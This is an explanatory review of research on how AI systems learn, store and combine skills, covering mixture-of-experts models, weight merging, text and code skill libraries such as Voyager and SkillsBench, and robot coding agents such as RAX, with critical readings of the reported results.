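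Mixture-of-experts models are less modular than they look. Some of their layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Training adjusts the router and the experts to reduce prediction errors, so an expert may not match anything a person would call a skill. One expert might process fragments of both recipes and tax forms, and a description of dicing might pass through a dozen experts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts could help keep unrelated abilities apart, but that several experts might each have to learn the same principle. It offers no data on which effect is larger.

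### What skills save in planning

Skills make planning easier because they reduce the number of decisions. If a robot has four possible actions at each of 12 steps, the number of possible sequences is

4¹² = 16,777,216

If it has four skills that each last four steps, it makes only three decisions, and the number of possible plans is

4³ = 64

The smaller search can miss solutions, because those 64 plans cover only 64 of the 16.8 million sequences. If the job requires peeling and none of the four skills is peeling, none of the 64 plans will work.

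The robot can keep its single actions as a fallback, which gives it eight choices at each decision. Suppose it tries plans with the fewest decisions first. If three skills are enough for the job, it finds the solution within 8 + 8² + 8³ = 584 plans. If one skill is missing and the robot must replace it with four single actions, the solution takes six decisions, and the robot has to try up to 299,592 plans. That is over 500 times as many, but still far fewer than 16.8 million.

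A larger library is more likely to contain the right skill but takes longer to search. With 80 skills, there are 512,000 possible three-skill plans. If starting conditions allow only ten skills at each step, the number falls to 1,000.

### Finding skills without labels

A person or an algorithm has to decide what the skills are. People can divide recordings into steps and label them, but this is slow, and their divisions may not suit the robot.

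An older method, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018, lets an agent practise without a task. The agent receives a skill number, z, and acts for a while, and a second network tries to guess the number from the situations the agent reaches. The agent's reward at each step is

ln[q(z | s) / p(z)]

Here q(z | s) is the probability the second network assigns to the right number in situation s, and p(z) is the probability of guessing it by chance. With four skills, p is 0.25. If the network assigns the right number a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 1.28, and if it assigns 0.25, the reward is 0. The agent therefore learns behaviours that are easy to tell apart. These behaviours may not be useful, because a robot could earn a high reward by learning four different ways to wave its arm.

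Recordings of useful work give a program more information for identifying skills. In *Policy Compatible Skill Incremental Learning via Lazy Learning Interface*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a program that divides recorded behaviour into groups without labels and treats each group as a skill. Their simulated kitchen robot receives recordings in four batches. With each task divided most finely, the average score rose from 61.5% to 75.5% when they increased the number of skills per batch from 10 to 40.

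Finer divisions evidently helped, but grouping by similarity doesn't guarantee that a skill has a clear purpose. Wiping a table and spreading butter involve similar arm movements, so a program might group them as one skill. Lee and colleagues expect this kind of grouping to work less well when the behaviour is more varied or the data noisier, as they would be in most homes.

### When one skill ends where the next cannot start

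Two skills that work well separately can fail in sequence. Under the options framework, if the first option ends in a state that doesn't meet the second one's starting conditions, the second doesn't run.

Suppose a robot can pick up a mug 95% of the time. It can also pour from a mug 95% of the time, provided it is holding the handle. The two tests suggest that the robot will succeed at both in a row about 90% of the time. But if 30% of its successful grasps are on the rim, the true figure is

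0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95 ≈ 0.63

An engineer could train the robot to pour from a mug it holds by the rim, restrict the grasping skill to handles, or add a skill that changes the grip. Skill chaining, which George Konidaris and Andrew Barto introduced in 2009, avoids the problem by learning skills backwards from the goal. The agent first learns a skill that reaches the goal, then one that ends where the first can start, and so on.

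This produces skills that fit one particular chain. A general library has to allow for combinations that nobody planned, and the number of ordered pairs grows from 380 with 20 skills to 6,320 with 80. Changing a skill to work better with one skill may also make it work worse with another. Gripping a mug by the handle is good for pouring but gets in the way when the robot has to hang the mug on a hook.

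### When a better skill breaks an old plan

A skill library also has to change as the robot learns, and those changes can break plans that used to work. Programmers have the same problem when an update to shared code breaks programs that use it.

Lee and colleagues measured this in their simulated kitchen. Each of the 24 tasks has a high-level policy that picks a skill by its number, and a separate network, the decoder, turns that choice into movements. Song and colleagues' survey of manipulation research similarly divides planning from producing actions. Lee and colleagues trained the task policies after the first batch of recordings, then updated the skills with three more batches and tested the original policies again without retraining them.

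| How the skills changed | Original policies, first skills | Original policies, later skills | New policies, final skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on new recordings | 45.0% | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| Fine-tuning with replay | 46.8% | 27.1% | 57.7% |
| A new adapter for each batch | 45.0% | 47.6% | 83.6% |
| SIL-C | 52.9% | 71.5% | 87.2% |

The scores are percentages of the maximum reward, and the middle column averages the three later batches. Fine-tuning the decoder ruined the original policies because each skill number now produced different movements. Adapters, which are small sets of added weights, protected the original policies by leaving the old skills unchanged. But they hardly improved those policies, because the policies had never learned to call the new skills.

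SIL-C, the researchers' own method, adds a layer that checks each choice of skill before the decoder carries it out. It compares the current situation with demonstrations of the task to predict what the robot should achieve next, then checks whether the chosen skill has produced similar results in the recordings. If it hasn't, SIL-C switches to a skill that has, picking the one whose usual starting situations are most like the current one. If no skill qualifies, it keeps the original choice.

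SIL-C tests whether two results are similar by dividing the difference between them by the skill's usual variation. Suppose a skill leaves the kettle 10 cm from the edge of the stove on average, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The cut-off is meant to include 99% of the skill's normal results, which for a single measurement means about 2.6 standard deviations. SIL-C would therefore accept a target of 13 cm, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the average, and reject a target of 20 cm, which is 5 standard deviations away.

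In one example, the original policy had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and open a cabinet. It had trouble because the first batch hadn't taught the robot to move the kettle. After later batches, SIL-C substituted newer skills and the same policy completed the task. The robot did much worse when the researchers replaced the policy with random choices, so the extra layer still needs the policy to supply a plan it can correct.

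The advantage was larger when each batch introduced clearly different skills. With adapters alone, the original policies' score stayed at about 14.5%, and SIL-C raised it by an average of 42.5 points.

All of these results come from simulators that report object positions directly. With five times as much noise in those readings, the final score with SIL-C fell from 87.2% to 23.1%, and adapters alone scored 15.9%. Neither score is evidence that the system is ready for a real kitchen, where a robot has to work out positions from camera images.

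### One ability in several places

SIL-C can replace one skill with another because its skills are numbered. Most networks learn whole tasks without dividing them into skills. Kumar and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often splits what should be one ability into several disconnected pieces and mixes each piece with unrelated abilities. They call this a fractured entangled representation. Ideally, a network would instead have a unified factored representation, which contains each ability once and keeps independent abilities separate.

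Two small networks that calculate the size of a number, |x|, can show what fracturing means:

unified: y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

fractured: y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x)

If k, a and b are all 1, the two networks give the same answers. Suppose a developer wants to halve the output but has only positive examples. Changing k to 0.5 also corrects the output for negative numbers, so the unified network gives 2 for −4. The fractured network still gives 4 for −4 because the examples affect only a. Similarly, if a robot had separate dicing abilities for onions and carrots, better training on onions would not improve how it diced carrots.

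The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by converting the position of every pixel into a colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and a program randomly altered the networks that drew them to make the next 15. One line of pictures eventually led to an image of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues gave the skull network's design random weights and trained it to draw the same skull by gradient descent, the standard training method. The two pictures look identical, but the networks work very differently. Symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers of the bred network and the later layers build on them, while in the trained network symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or close one eye, but every such change in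 the trained network distorts the picture.

They think the order of learning explains much of this. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before the skull did, so the skull inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process required learning symmetry first.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tested whether the difference matters for later learning. They repeatedly trained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, such as the skull's mouth opening and closing. After 30 rounds, the rest of the face was still intact in the bred network, but the gradient-trained network had corrupted it. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull and trained the networks on that, both kinds forgot badly.

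Experiments with |x| gave a similar result. Networks built by hand around the symmetry forgot less than trained ones when the slope changed in at least five small steps, but more when the new target was a saw-tooth pattern. A well-organized network therefore resists forgetting only when the new material fits its organization, which a robot at work can't count on.

Adding spare units to the bred networks also made them forget more. This is compatible with the finding by Harmon and colleagues that larger language models usually forget less, because adding untrained units to a finished network is very different from training a large network from the start.

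### Are large models fractured too?

Each Picbreeder network draws a single picture, so findings about these networks may not apply to language models. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on trillions of skulls might have to learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they think it might instead just accumulate more special cases.

Their evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed to do the same with the words in a sentence. Three attempts are very few, and the second comparison isn't quite fair, because replacing words, unlike replacing numbers, can make a sentence ungrammatical. These models are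 also old.

The hypothesis is hard to test from a network's answers alone. A wrong answer can have many causes, and the trained skull network shows that a fractured network can give perfect answers. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), which adds a term to the training loss to encourage better-organized networks, says that a mechanistic understanding of how these differ from fractured networks is still undeveloped.

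The results are mixed even among small image networks. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models chose the pictures. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its weights didn't neatly control features such as the mouth or eyes. The paper also points out that the original comparison mixes two differences, because breeding changes both a network's structure and its weights, while gradient descent changed only the weights.

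### Adding trained weights together

If skills stayed separate inside networks, a developer could teach them to different copies of a model and then add up the changes:

w = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) + (w₂ − w₀)

Here w₀ is the original weights, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights after training on each skill. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues popularized this method in 2022 as task arithmetic. Developers can merge LoRA adapters the same way, by adding both sets of changes to the original matrix.

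The two-weight network from the discussion of forgetting shows where this goes wrong. Task A is to output 5 for the input (2, 1), and task B is to output 1 for the input (1, 2). Suppose both weights start at 0.

| Weights | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 5) | Output on B (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Trained on B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Changes added | 2.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 5 |
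| Changes averaged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Trained on both together | 3 | −1 | 5 | 1 |

Each separately trained network does its own task perfectly, but adding together the changes from training ruins task B, and averaging them ruins both tasks. This happens because the tasks' inputs overlap, which also causes forgetting. With no overlap, adding the changes would solve both tasks exactly.

In large networks, different tasks often overlap less, so merging can work fairly well. In 2023, Prateek Yadav and colleagues traced much of the remaining interference to small weight changes that contribute little and to weights that different tasks change in opposite directions. Their method, TIES-Merging, discards the small changes and, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the stronger direction. This reduces interference but may discard changes that a task needed.

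Zhang and colleagues trained adapters on 100 sets of questions, merging each adapter before training the next, which lets later training adjust to the earlier changes. But their test measured whether the model retained what it learned from each set, not whether it could combine what it learned from different sets. Merging a model trained on recipes with one trained on French may produce a model that retains both abilities but can't write good recipes in French.

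Separate adapters suit tasks that use one skill after another, but a robot that has to stir a pot while holding it steady needs both skills at once.

### Can large networks do without separate skills?

Alternatively, large networks may learn to separate and recombine abilities without explicit modules. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think so in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes. Each token stood for one combination of the five outputs, so nothing in the data showed that there were five parts.

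A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions (independent directions in its internal signals) to track every combination of hidden states, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in those signals. Larger networks, which had room for all 242, gave similar results. When added noise made the processes impossible to separate perfectly, the networks still started with about ten dimensions and added more only later.

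This is good evidence that gradient descent doesn't always entangle what a network learns. But Shai and colleagues built their data from separate parts, which real tasks may not have. They consider it plausible that larger models also keep processes apart, but they haven't shown it. Keeping five processes apart also doesn't show that a network learns each ability only once.

Two other studies found some order in large models. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal signals into recurring patterns called features, on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features that a small autoencoder found also appeared in all five larger ones, so they are probably real parts of the model's signals. *Beyond Language* (2026) found that language models represent the same concept similarly in different formats. The pattern partly held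 for concepts left out of the analysis, which a simple classifier could identify 29–43% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. These results count against extreme fracturing, but representing the concept of dicing similarly across formats doesn't show that a model reuses one procedure for doing it.

A more direct test would be to improve an ability in one setting and check whether it also improves in others. For example, a developer could teach a model a new rounding rule using only recipes, then check whether the model also applies it to invoices and whether any unrelated ability has changed. If the rule carries over and nothing else changes, the model has something that works like a reusable skill, even if nobody can find its boundaries.

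Researchers could also compare an ordinary network with a modular system trained on the same recordings. With 20 skills, they could include 40 of the 380 ordered pairs in training and test both systems on the other 340, then on chains of three, four and five skills. They would have to confirm that the withheld pairs were absent from the data, which π0.7's developers could not do. If the ordinary network performed as well as the modular system as the chains got longer, robots would not need explicit modules to combine skills. Engineers might still prefer modules, because a faulty skill with clear boundaries, such as one stored as text or code, is much easier to find and replace.

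## Skill libraries written as text and code

A language-model agent can store a skill outside its weights, as written instructions or a program. This avoids catastrophic forgetting and makes a faulty skill easy to correct or delete. But the agent has to write a skill worth keeping, find it when it is needed and adapt it to a slightly different task, and each of these steps often fails.

### Voyager

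An early and influential example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools that let them obtain better materials. The agent ran on GPT-4 with frozen weights, so it stored everything it learned in a collection of short programs.

In Voyager, GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program for it. Voyager runs the program in the game and reports any problems, such as needing two more planks, and GPT-4 revises the program. A separate copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. If the program still fails after four rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. If it works, Voyager stores it with a short description. For each later task, Voyager retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the plan and puts them in GPT-4's context window. New programs can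 call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe can reuse the one for making sticks.

To test the library, Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with no items and gave it four new tasks. The agent had three attempts at each task, with up to 50 rounds of prompting per attempt.

| New task | Rounds without the library | Rounds with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3 attempts succeeded) | 19 |
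| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 26 | 18 |

Another agent, AutoGPT, failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four when given the library.

This is evidence of reuse, though from very few attempts. Minecraft also suits a skill library unusually well, because its recipes never change and many advanced tools need the same materials. In the first world, the library made little difference to wooden and stone tools but helped more with iron ones. Voyager also acted by calling ready-made commands, so it didn't have to work out how to handle objects.

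### Higher scores without reuse

Two other library systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, improved their scores in mathematics, but *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that reuse contributed little to the gains.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs that a computer can check and stores lemmas (small proven results) for use in later proofs. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues searched the published logs of solved problems and found that 1,233 lemmas had appeared in the model's input at the final step. Only one appeared word for word in two solutions. In case the model had reworded the others, they also searched for the lemmas' names and found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in three.

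A lemma could still have helped as an example, even if the model didn't copy it. To test this, the researchers gave every problem its own library, so nothing learned on one problem could help with another. On a sample of 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each, this version solved only one fewer problem than the original.

TroVE stores Python functions in a library. It writes 15 solutions to each problem, five of them using the library, and chooses the most common answer. In 3,201 test questions, stored functions contributed to three correct solutions, one that checked for a perfect square and two that checked for a prime number. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then removed the library but still had TroVE write 15 solutions to each problem. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

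*Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) attributes the gains reported for two library-learning systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, mainly to correcting failed attempts and choosing the most common answer. An agent with a library often gets extra attempts or checks, so comparing it with an agent that gets no such extras can wrongly credit the library for the improvement. A follow-up by the same researchers, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), therefore calls for giving both agents the same computing budget.

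These experiments used GPT-4o-mini and a seven-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, both now very old. The researchers suspect that the mathematics questions offered little to reuse, because they varied so much and Python's standard libraries already contained the functions the questions had in common. The results therefore explain two systems' gains, but they don't show that language models can't reuse skills.

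### Skill folders and SkillsBench

Anthropic introduced a standard format for skills in October 2025, and other companies' agents have since adopted it. Each skill is a folder with a file of instructions, which begins with a name and a one-line description. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. To save space, the agent can read the descriptions first and open the full instructions only when a skill looks relevant. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, so a hundred files of that length would take up 120,000 tokens, while a hundred descriptions of 30 tokens each would take up 3,000.

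In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills, including some duplicates. They tested how much good skills help on 87 tasks, such as analysing company filings and detecting network intrusions. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness (the software around the model) three times on each task, with and without skills supplied by people. The skills could contain general expertise but not the answer to the task.

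Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination of model and harness improved. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands harness rose from 45.7% to 54.1%. Skills helped least in mathematics and software engineering, where models already know most of the procedures. They could help much more when an agent lacked one specialized method. On a task about identifying floods from river data, agents succeeded 1.9% of the time without a skill and 68.5% of the time with one that described the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method.

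A user who picks a public skill at random should expect a smaller gain, because Li and colleagues chose skills that averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They also rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The set of tasks has changed since the first version, so *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

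### Skills that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues also had three models write their own skills. Each model wrote its skills in one session, then attempted the task with them in a fresh session.

| Model and harness | No skills | Model's own skills | Skills supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
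| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models did worse with their own skills than with none. In a sample of runs the researchers read, the agent often did not open the skills. In another case, a skill wrongly specified millimetres as the unit for a scanned object's measurements, and the agent submitted a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. Li and colleagues later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre interpretation, which makes this example less clear-cut. The most impressive success used a skill that served as an answer key because it listed the exact faults in the program the agent had to fix.

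The test was also harsh because the model was instructed to write the skill without solving the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked.

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of writing skills, including some that let the model learn from attempts. It used 20 tasks, each with two to six versions that differed in details such as the input data. Six Claude and Gemini models wrote skills from one version of each task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those skills on all the versions. The results for model-written skills are averages over the six models.

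| How the skill was written | Success rate | Tokens used to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% | 727,000 |
| By a model in one pass | 30.4% | 461,000 |
| By a model, revised after its own attempt | 31.1% | 390,000 |
| By a model, revised with a teacher's hints | 27.5% | 528,000 |
| By a model using Anthropic's skill-writing procedure | 27.3% | 406,000 |
| By people | 74.5% | 590,000 |

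Most of the model-written skills worked on some versions of a task and failed on others. Their success rates were about the same on the first example as on the rest, or slightly lower, which suggests that they had not fitted that example too closely. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the skills lacked steps that every version needed. Presumably the agent filled the gaps correctly on some versions and not on others.

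Scores from an automated judge support this explanation. The judge rated model-written skills as covering about 37–41% of the important points on average, compared with 93% for human-written skills. However, it took some of those points from the human-written skills, which biases the comparison in their favour.

Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills. When the skills were written in one pass, those from Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 28.2%, compared with 30.3% for those from the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More revision didn't reliably help either. In a longer test on office tasks, a model that revised its skills using only its own judgement improved briefly and then got much worse. It kept improving for four rounds when it was given hints by a teacher with access to the human-written skills.

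Model-written skills helped in Zhong and colleagues' test but hurt in Li and colleagues', probably in part because the two groups chose tasks differently. Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that their agent usually failed without a skill, so a bad skill could do little damage. Li and colleagues' agents could already do 36–47% of the tasks, and a bad skill could make them fail those.

The procedure for writing skills also matters with newer models. *SkillAlchemy* (2026) has GPT-5.5 work out a task's unstated requirements and organize its research before writing the skill. Removing any one of the procedure's four main components lowered the success rate by 5.0–15.7 percentage points.

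### Skills from successful and failed runs

Records of real attempts can be better material for a skill, provided some of them succeeded. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) turned records of five earlier runs into either a skill or cleaned-up notes on what the agent had done. On a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time with neither, 75.5% with skills made from five successful runs, and 44.5% with notes on the same runs. With skills made from five failed runs, it succeeded 51.6% of the time.

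Across all matched comparisons, agents succeeded in 61.9% of cases with skills, 59.1% with no record and 55.9% with notes. Skills mostly helped by giving the agent a reliable order of steps and checks, and rarely by supplying missing facts. The notes included dead ends and failed attempts, and agents using them ran out of time more often.

The experiment appears to have tested each skill on the task it came from. It therefore shows that a skill can summarize experience well, but provides less evidence about whether the experience helps with other tasks.

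### How a growing library can hurt

Each skill added to a library is another that the agent could mistake for the right one. Jiang and colleagues gave agents collections of 5 to 100 skills, always including the ones intended for the task. The proportion of skills used that were the intended ones fell from 29.6% with 5 skills to 3.3% with 100. The agents still found most of the intended skills, but they also looked through many others. Reading thirty skills of median length to find one would take about 36,000 tokens.

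Similar skills led to more wrong choices than a large collection did. When a program had to pick the best match from descriptions alone, its first choice was right 93.2% of the time among 100 skills if the others were clearly different, but 70.5% of the time among five if the others were similar.

A large library also needs a good search method. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assembles 216,938 skills that agents can find by searching for keywords in the titles. With this kind of search, an agent that needs help with invoices could miss a skill called "Matching supplier bills".

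Skills, like notes, can also become outdated. If the agent writes a new skill without deleting the old one, the library has two nearly identical entries, and only one is correct. Even a current skill can be wrong for a particular job. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) found limited gains from skills in real software projects, and some results got worse when a skill's advice conflicted with the project.

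Opening too many skills, even relevant ones, can also reduce their benefit. In Li and colleagues' tests, tasks with one to three skills gained 18–19 points, while those with four or more gained 10. The tasks differed between these groups, so the extra skills may not have caused the smaller gain.

A larger library doesn't necessarily lower success. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, success rose from 36.4% with 5 skills to 39.3% with 100, even though the agents used many of the wrong skills. The agents may have been good at ignoring bad advice, or the skills may never have helped them much. The experiment didn't test the same agents without skills, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

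Better retrieval can also keep a large library usable. *Group of Skills* (2026) retrieves related skills together. Using GPT-5.4, it scored 39.9 with a library of 1,000 skills and 39.4 with 2,000.

### Evidence that stored skills pay off

*Skill1* (2026) reports the strongest result in favour of a learned library. It trains an agent by reinforcement learning while the agent builds and uses a collection of skills. The full agent succeeded in 97.5% of its tasks, compared with 80.9% for an agent with the same base model and training budget but no library. The gap was more than 28 points on two types of task that required several procedures in sequence, where reuse should help most. The agent's weights also changed as it learned to select and use skills, so a frozen model might gain less from the same library.

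Stored skills can also save money by reducing the number of tokens an agent uses. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, an agent used 727,000 tokens with no skill and 390,000 with a skill that a model had revised. If writing the skill took a million tokens, the savings would exceed that by the third use. But the agent with the revised skill still failed more than two-thirds of the time, and an agent that gives up quickly also uses fewer tokens. The human-written skills are better evidence of savings, because they cut token use by 19% while raising the success rate to 74.5%.

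### The removal test

The simplest test of reuse is to remove the library and leave everything else the same, including the number of attempts. If the success rate doesn't fall, the agent didn't need the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested TroVE this way.

Removing the skills also shortens the model's input, and extra text might affect the model regardless of its content. A second control therefore replaces the right skills with skills for other tasks, keeping the length and format similar. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time with no library, 57% with the wrong skills and 60% with the right ones, only 3 of the 10 points gained come from the content of the skills.

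*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) includes a control of this kind, but cautions that irrelevant instructions can change how a model behaves. If the wrong skills lowered success to 40%, comparing the right skills only with them would make the right ones look twice as useful as they are. Researchers therefore need both controls. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length. This omission could matter for a gain of a few points, but hardly for the jump from 1.9% to 68.5% on the flood task.

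A skill library can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise complete, so researchers should also count these failures separately from the tasks the agent completes only with the library's help. A library that adds ten successes and eight failures has the same net effect as one that adds two successes and no failures, but it is much less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study by Tank and Nama of nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks, in which the best skills did better mainly because they caused fewer such failures.

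Finally, the skill has to come from a different task. Li and colleagues mainly showed that agents can use other people's expertise, and Zhong and colleagues tested new versions of the same task. Voyager's trial in a new world was closer to the reuse needed for general capability, because the agent built its library on earlier tasks and then attempted new tasks with and without that library. Researchers could repeat the trial with a current model on several hundred tasks and add a third group of attempts using the wrong skills.

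## Robots that practise, store and combine skills

A robot that takes on new jobs over many months has to handle objects, keep what it has learned and use it in later jobs. Some researchers keep training the robot's network and try to preserve its earlier skills. Others leave the network unchanged and have a coding agent store each skill as a program. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs.

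### Adding adapters to a robot model

Like other networks, a vision-language-action model can forget how to wipe tables when a developer fine-tunes it to open drawers. *CLARE* (2026) proposes adding adapters to the model and selecting among them automatically. Adapters are small sets of added weights, which protected old skills in Lee and colleagues' simulated kitchen.

A home robot needs to choose adapters automatically because nobody there will label each job for it, but it can choose the wrong one. If each adapter succeeds at its own task 90% of the time and the robot picks the right one 95% of the time, its success rate falls to about 86%, assuming the wrong adapter always fails.

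### How RAX learns to use an air fryer

*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system in which a coding agent learns by practising on a robot. In most tests the agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights never changed. The agent receives a written instruction, sometimes a few pictures of the finished task, and a limited number of practice attempts. It can read the robot's sensors and command its movements, but it can't alter the robot's controllers or safety limits.

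The agent had to use a real robot arm to open an air fryer's drawer, put a banana inside and close the drawer. It had no demonstrations and no model of the fryer. At first it controlled the arm directly, choosing each movement after looking at the result of the last one. This took about 75 minutes, and it used the arm and cameras for only three of them. The banana was 18 cm long and the basket 19 cm wide. When the agent released the banana from a level hand, it touched the top of the fryer, so the agent tilted the hand by 60 degrees.

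The agent then wrote a program of about 1,500 lines to do the task without it. The cameras measure depth, so the program can turn each pixel into a point in space. It finds the fryer by fitting a circle to the points on the lid:

x² + y² = 2ax + 2by + k

The centre of the circle is (a, b) and its radius is √(k + a² + b²). The program finds the values of a, b and k that fit the points best, discards the points furthest from the circle, and repeats this six times. It then looks for the handle outside the lid to work out which way to pull. Because the program measures afresh each time, it can find the fryer even after somebody has moved it.

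Finally, the agent ran the program nine times and fixed errors between runs. In the first run, the robot's elbow hit a camera, and the agent afterwards planned only arm positions that kept clear of the cameras. Three later runs stopped partway and needed help. Four runs succeeded cleanly without help, including one after the operator moved the fryer and another after the operator rotated it. The program needed about 18 seconds of computation, whereas the model had spent 72 minutes reasoning during its first success.

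On real robots, a skill enters the shared library only after it has worked without supervision. The library stores the code, the conditions in which it applies and a record of the successful run. Since the code also checks whether each step has worked, the stored skill is close to what Sutton and colleagues call an option.

### What the 37.4-point gain measures

Huang and colleagues report in their abstract that RAX beat the best earlier models by an average of 37.4 percentage points, but the five gains listed in their introduction average 30.4 points.

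| Benchmark | RAX | Best earlier result | Gain | Gain used for the 37.4 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, seven tasks | 78.3% | 24.9% | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, six household tasks | 46.5% | 8.2% | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| HumanoidArena, seven tasks | 89.8% | 81.9% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| DexJoCo, eleven tasks with jointed hands | 96.7% | 65.3% | 31.4 | 45.5 |
| LIBERO-Pro, moved objects | 84.4% | 63.2% | 21.2 | 42.1 |
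| Average | | | 30.4 | 37.4 |

According to an appendix, Huang and colleagues counted only the five two-armed tasks in DexJoCo for the larger average. On LIBERO-Pro, they compared RAX with the best learned policy, which scored 42.3%, and left out a rival coding agent that scored 63.2%. The 30.4-point average is fairer because it includes every task tested and the strongest competitor.

The BEHAVIOR-1K gain also calls for caution because, on five of its six tasks, the agent was still present during the test and could step in. On three of those, it also received reports on how an earlier program had done in the other nine test scenes, so the test scenes were not entirely new to it. Only the book-boxing task used a program running alone. That program scored 26.7%, while the five highest-ranked entries in the 2025 competition all scored zero.

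More practice usually raised scores. In RoboDojo, the score for plugging in a charger rose from 26% after four practice attempts to 94% after eight. The score for making toast in varied scenes rose from 2.5% after 16 attempts to 47.2% after 64, but the score for hanging up mugs stayed between 33% and 39% over the same range. Luck also affected scores. In DexJoCo, each result came from a single session that started from scratch, and the score for a two-armed assembly task was 96% with a limit of 16 attempts but 72% with a limit of 32.

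LIBERO-Pro gives the best evidence of transfer. The best learned policy's success rate fell from 98.8% on the original layouts to 42.3% when the objects changed places, while RAX's fell from 98.5% to 76.0% without practice on the new layouts. The agent then practised on the new layouts for five of the 40 tasks, with at most five attempts at each, which raised the average to 84.4%. In one of these tasks, the cabinet had moved to the other side of the table and faced the opposite way, and the program failed every time. The agent added 36 lines that mirrored the coordinates, and the program then succeeded in all 50 test layouts. Practice helped much less on a task of putting a mug in a microwave, where it raised the success rate only from 0% to 2%.

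### Better sensors and time to practise

RAX had depth measurements in these tests, while most vision-language-action models use ordinary colour images. When Huang and colleagues removed depth on three RoboDojo tasks, the average score across four comparisons with equal practice fell from 31.1% to 13.8%.

Without depth, RAX beat the best learned policy on only one of the three tasks. It scored 33.3% to the policy's 8.0% at sweeping blocks, but 13.9% to 20.2% at hanging mugs and 7.8% to 38.0% at making toast. More practice might have narrowed these gaps. A company can fit its robot with a depth camera, so RAX's advantage with depth is real in practice, but the benchmark gains don't show that programs would beat learned policies that had the same sensors.

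RAX also practises each task before the test, though in different scenes. The learned policies were usually prepared too, for example with 100 demonstrations per task in HumanoidArena and DexJoCo. RAX had three per task in HumanoidArena. When Huang and colleagues removed the recorded movements from those demonstrations and allowed more practice, RAX scored 81.9%, the same as the best earlier model. The comparison is therefore mostly between practice and demonstrations, and it gives little evidence of how a robot would do on its first attempt at an unfamiliar job.

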